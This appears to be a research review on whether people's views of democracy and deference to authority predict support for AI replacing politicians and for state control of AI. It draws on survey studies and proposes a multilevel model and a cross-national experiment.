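In Germany, people's ideas of democracy predict whether they would let AI replace politicians. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 people aged 18 to 74 to rate six uses of AI on a five-point scale. The uses ranged from routine administration to making decisions in place of politicians and standing for election. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint on average, and about 10% of respondents rated replacing politicians at the midpoint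 or higher.

The survey also measured support for five conceptions of democracy. The table shows how support for each was related to support for AI replacing politicians, controlling for general optimism about AI and other factors.

| Conception | Main idea | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Different views compete, and people can challenge decisions | Lower (the strongest link) |
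| Populist | Politics should carry out the people's one true will | Lower |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Politics should give people whatever they currently want | Higher |
| Post-democratic | Citizens should leave politicians to get on with governing | Higher |
| Technocratic | Experts should find the best solution | No clear link |

All the predictors together explained only 16% of the variation in support for replacing politicians with AI, so the conceptions of democracy can account for only part of that. These conceptions hardly mattered for support for AI in administration or as an adviser to politicians. Optimism about AI was the main predictor of both, and the models explained 41% and 35% of the variation, respectively.

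The post-democratic conception is the closest to deference, and people who hold it are more open to rule by AI. But König describes it partly as a wish not to be bothered by politics, so their openness may come from indifference to whether politicians or machines govern rather than from deference to authority.

*Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) reports a survey of 703 Jewish Israelis conducted in April 2023, during protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. People on the left and in the centre supported AI in government decisions more than people on the right did. Since respect for authority tends to matter more to people on the right, this seems to count against the idea that people who defer to authority also defer to machines. But the right was also in power, so its supporters had less reason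 to want AI to take over some of their leaders' decisions. The survey had no separate measure of authority attitudes, so its results can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

Gur and colleagues also looked at what predicted support within each camp, measuring support on a six-point scale. Each extra point of belief that AI decisions would be legitimate was associated with 0.39 points more support on the right and 0.29 on the centre-left. These links are unsurprising, because calling AI decisions fair and safe is already close to supporting them. On the centre-left, people who felt more able to influence politics were slightly less supportive, by 0.08 points for each extra point of felt influence.

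### Experts as a stand-in for AI

Research on government by experts offers an analogy, since experts, like AI, could rule without being elected. In *Experts replacing governments?*, Vittori and Paulis (2024) used World Values Survey answers from about 145,000 people in 58 countries between 1995 and 2020. About 61% thought it would be good to have experts, not governments, make decisions. People with authoritarian attitudes were more likely to think so in North America, Latin America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. In the combined data, the effect of authoritarian attitudes was about three times that of having little interest in politics.

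If the analogy holds, authoritarian people should also welcome decisions by AI. König's results give a reason to doubt this, because people who wanted experts to rule were not clearly more willing to let AI replace politicians. They may have been thinking of human experts, who have qualifications and rank. Flanders and Nungsari found that people who liked expert decision-making viewed AI more favourably, but the question was about AI's effect on humanity, not whether it should govern.

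Vittori and Paulis also used only one item to measure authoritarianism. In the later surveys, it was about the army taking over when the government is incompetent, and in the earlier ones, it was about whether democracies are bad at keeping order. Both are rather different from deference. Someone who wants the army to remove a government hardly defers to that government, and someone loyal to the government has a reason to reject rule by experts. Sokolov also found that the army item works differently from country to country.

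### Four explanations and what they predict

At least four explanations could connect authority attitudes with views on AI, or account for the lack of a connection. They make different predictions.

| Explanation | Who would accept AI in place of officials? | Who would want the state to control AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Deference carries over to machines | Deferential people | Not deferential people in particular, since they would obey the AI itself |
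| Deference is loyalty to human leaders | People who are not deferential | Deferential people, if their leaders want control |
| Distrust of politicians makes AI attractive | People who distrust politicians, deferential or not | People who trust the state |
| Perceived risk matters most | People who see little risk in AI | People who see a lot of risk |

The idea that deference to authority carries over to machines has little support. König's post-democratic respondents fit it, as do the small positive links with language models and chatbots in Britain, but the British results on cancer detection and driverless cars do not. Flanders and Nungsari's newer data don't support it either, since their 20-item authority measure is not among the several values they highlight as predictors of a favourable view of AI within countries.

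Loyalty to human leaders is plausible because *The Dark Side of Ideology* describes authoritarian submission as submission to "socially sanctioned authorities in positions of power". An AI isn't such an authority unless leaders make it one. This fits the popularity of police and welfare AI among authoritarian Britons, since officials would be using it. It fits less well with the fact that they aren't especially enthusiastic about a government regulator. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents with more confidence in their government did prefer it to firms as the rule-maker, but people can have confidence in a government without being deferential to it. The decisive case would be an AI that replaces a leader, but none of these studies compares people's views on that with their scores on a scale of submission.

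Distrust of politicians is a popular explanation for support for AI in government, but the evidence is mixed. The Washington Times (2025) quotes a political scientist who thinks that young Americans' openness to AI in government reflects dissatisfaction with its current leaders. In König's survey, people who were satisfied with democracy were somewhat less willing to let AI replace politicians, but political discontent otherwise predicted little. Flanders and Nungsari found that people with more confidence in government than their compatriots could be predicted to view AI less favourably, but in two of their three groups of countries, people who considered institutions competent and honest viewed AI more favourably.

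Perceived risk best explains who wants regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who saw AI as a risk agreed more that it needs regulating, while trust in government made no difference. Perceived risk could also explain why authoritarian Britons were less keen on AI laws. Only 9% of them worried that police facial recognition would discriminate, compared with 25% of libertarians, and 47% worried about false accusations, compared with 61% of libertarians. Sippy and colleagues didn't test whether these worries explain the difference in support for laws.

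Perceived risk and deference can both affect support for state control, however, and deference may also change perceived risk. Suppose each extra point of deference lowers perceived risk by 0.3 points, and each point of perceived risk raises support by 0.5. Deference then reduces support by 0.15 points through perceived risk. If each point of deference also raises support by 0.15 points through loyalty to the state, the two effects cancel out, and a survey would show no link between deference and support. Controlling for perceived risk would reveal the effect through loyalty but hide the effect through perceived risk, so researchers should report the link both with and without that control.

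### A model that separates people from countries

A *multilevel model* can estimate the link within countries and the link between them at the same time. For person *i* in country *j*, a simple version is:

**Y(i, j) = a + [w + v(j)] × [D(i, j) − M(j)] + b × M(j) + u(j) + e(i, j)**

- Y is the person's support for state control of AI.
- D is the person's deference, and M is the average deference in their country.
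- a is a constant.
- w is the average link within countries, or how much support changes when someone is one point more deferential than a compatriot.
- v is how far the link in country *j* differs from that average.
- b is the link between countries, or how much average support changes when average deference is one point higher.
- u is everything else that makes country *j* different, and e is everything else about the person.

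In the earlier example of three invented countries, w is −1 and b is 0.5, so b − w is 1.5. If two people are equally deferential but one lives in a country where average deference is one point higher, we would expect that person's support score to be 1.5 points higher. Someone with a deference score of 3, for instance, has a support score of 2 in country A and 5 in country B. The scores differ by 3 because average deference is two points higher in B, and 2 × 1.5 = 3.

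Leaving out v would force the link to be the same in every country, which is probably wrong. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, found that experience with AI and attitudes to free speech predicted people's views on moderating AI output more strongly in Germany than in the United States. Flanders and Nungsari found that optimism about science predicted a favourable view of AI strongly in mostly rich, secular countries, less strongly in a mixed group, and not clearly in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. If the link with deference averages 0.1 and has a standard deviation of 0.1 across countries, it will be negative in about one country in six, which the average alone would not show.

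Estimating w and v requires metric invariance for both the deference scale and the AI scale, and estimating b requires scalar invariance too. Unreliable scales weaken the estimated link. If the child-rearing scale has its typical reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.15, even if support for state control were measured perfectly. Researchers can reduce this problem by including the factor model for each scale in the multilevel model.

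The model also needs enough countries to estimate how they vary. Vittori and Paulis had too few for this when they analysed each continent separately, so they gave each country its own constant instead. That approach can still estimate w, but not b, because the constants absorb every difference between countries. It would suit a survey like Lundgren and Tallberg's, which has seven countries.

### A study that would test the hypothesis directly

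A direct test would ask the same people about deference and control of AI, and would include an experiment to separate the explanations. It could work like this:

1. Survey about 1,000 people in each of 30 countries, including rich autocracies and poor democracies, so that regime and income overlap less.
2. Measure submission to authority separately from punishment and tradition. *Differential Associations of Authoritarian Submission and Traditionalism with Fake-News Detection* points out that most studies combine them into one score. A 12-item submission scale already exists, and *Sex/Gender Beliefs are Strongly Related to Either Right-Wing Authoritarian Conventionalism* gives a sample statement: "Our leaders should be obeyed without question." Further items should cover doctors, police officers and parents, since people may defer to some authorities and not others.
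3. Ask about AI a few weeks later, so that people are less likely to match their answers to what they said about authority. Respondents would choose between pairs of proposals that vary who writes the rules, who inspects AI systems and who can switch them off. The options would include a ministry, a company and an international agency.
4. Run an experiment on delegation. Every respondent reads about a decision on a disability benefit. For a random half, the AI advises an official, who decides. For the other half, the AI decides in the official's place.
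5. Within each half, describe the official at random as honest or as someone who has taken bribes. Measure general distrust of politicians and the perceived risks of AI as well.

If deferential people also defer to machines, they should be more willing than others to accept the AI both as an adviser and as a replacement. If deference is loyalty to human leaders, they should be more willing to accept the adviser and less willing to accept the replacement. If distrust makes AI attractive, the bribes should make everyone more willing to accept the replacement. To test the effect of perceived risk, the researchers could give a random group a short account of AI errors and see whether it changes which regulator they choose.

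The experiment needs a large sample because it compares the effect of deference in two groups. A single country would need about 3,100 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the two standardised effects. The 30,000 respondents across 30 countries would be more than enough to detect an average difference of that size, but too few to measure it precisely in each country.

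Surveying the same respondents again after a change of government would provide a further test. If deferential people respect whoever holds office, they should favour state control of AI under both governments. If their support falls when a party they oppose takes power, the first survey mostly measured party loyalty.
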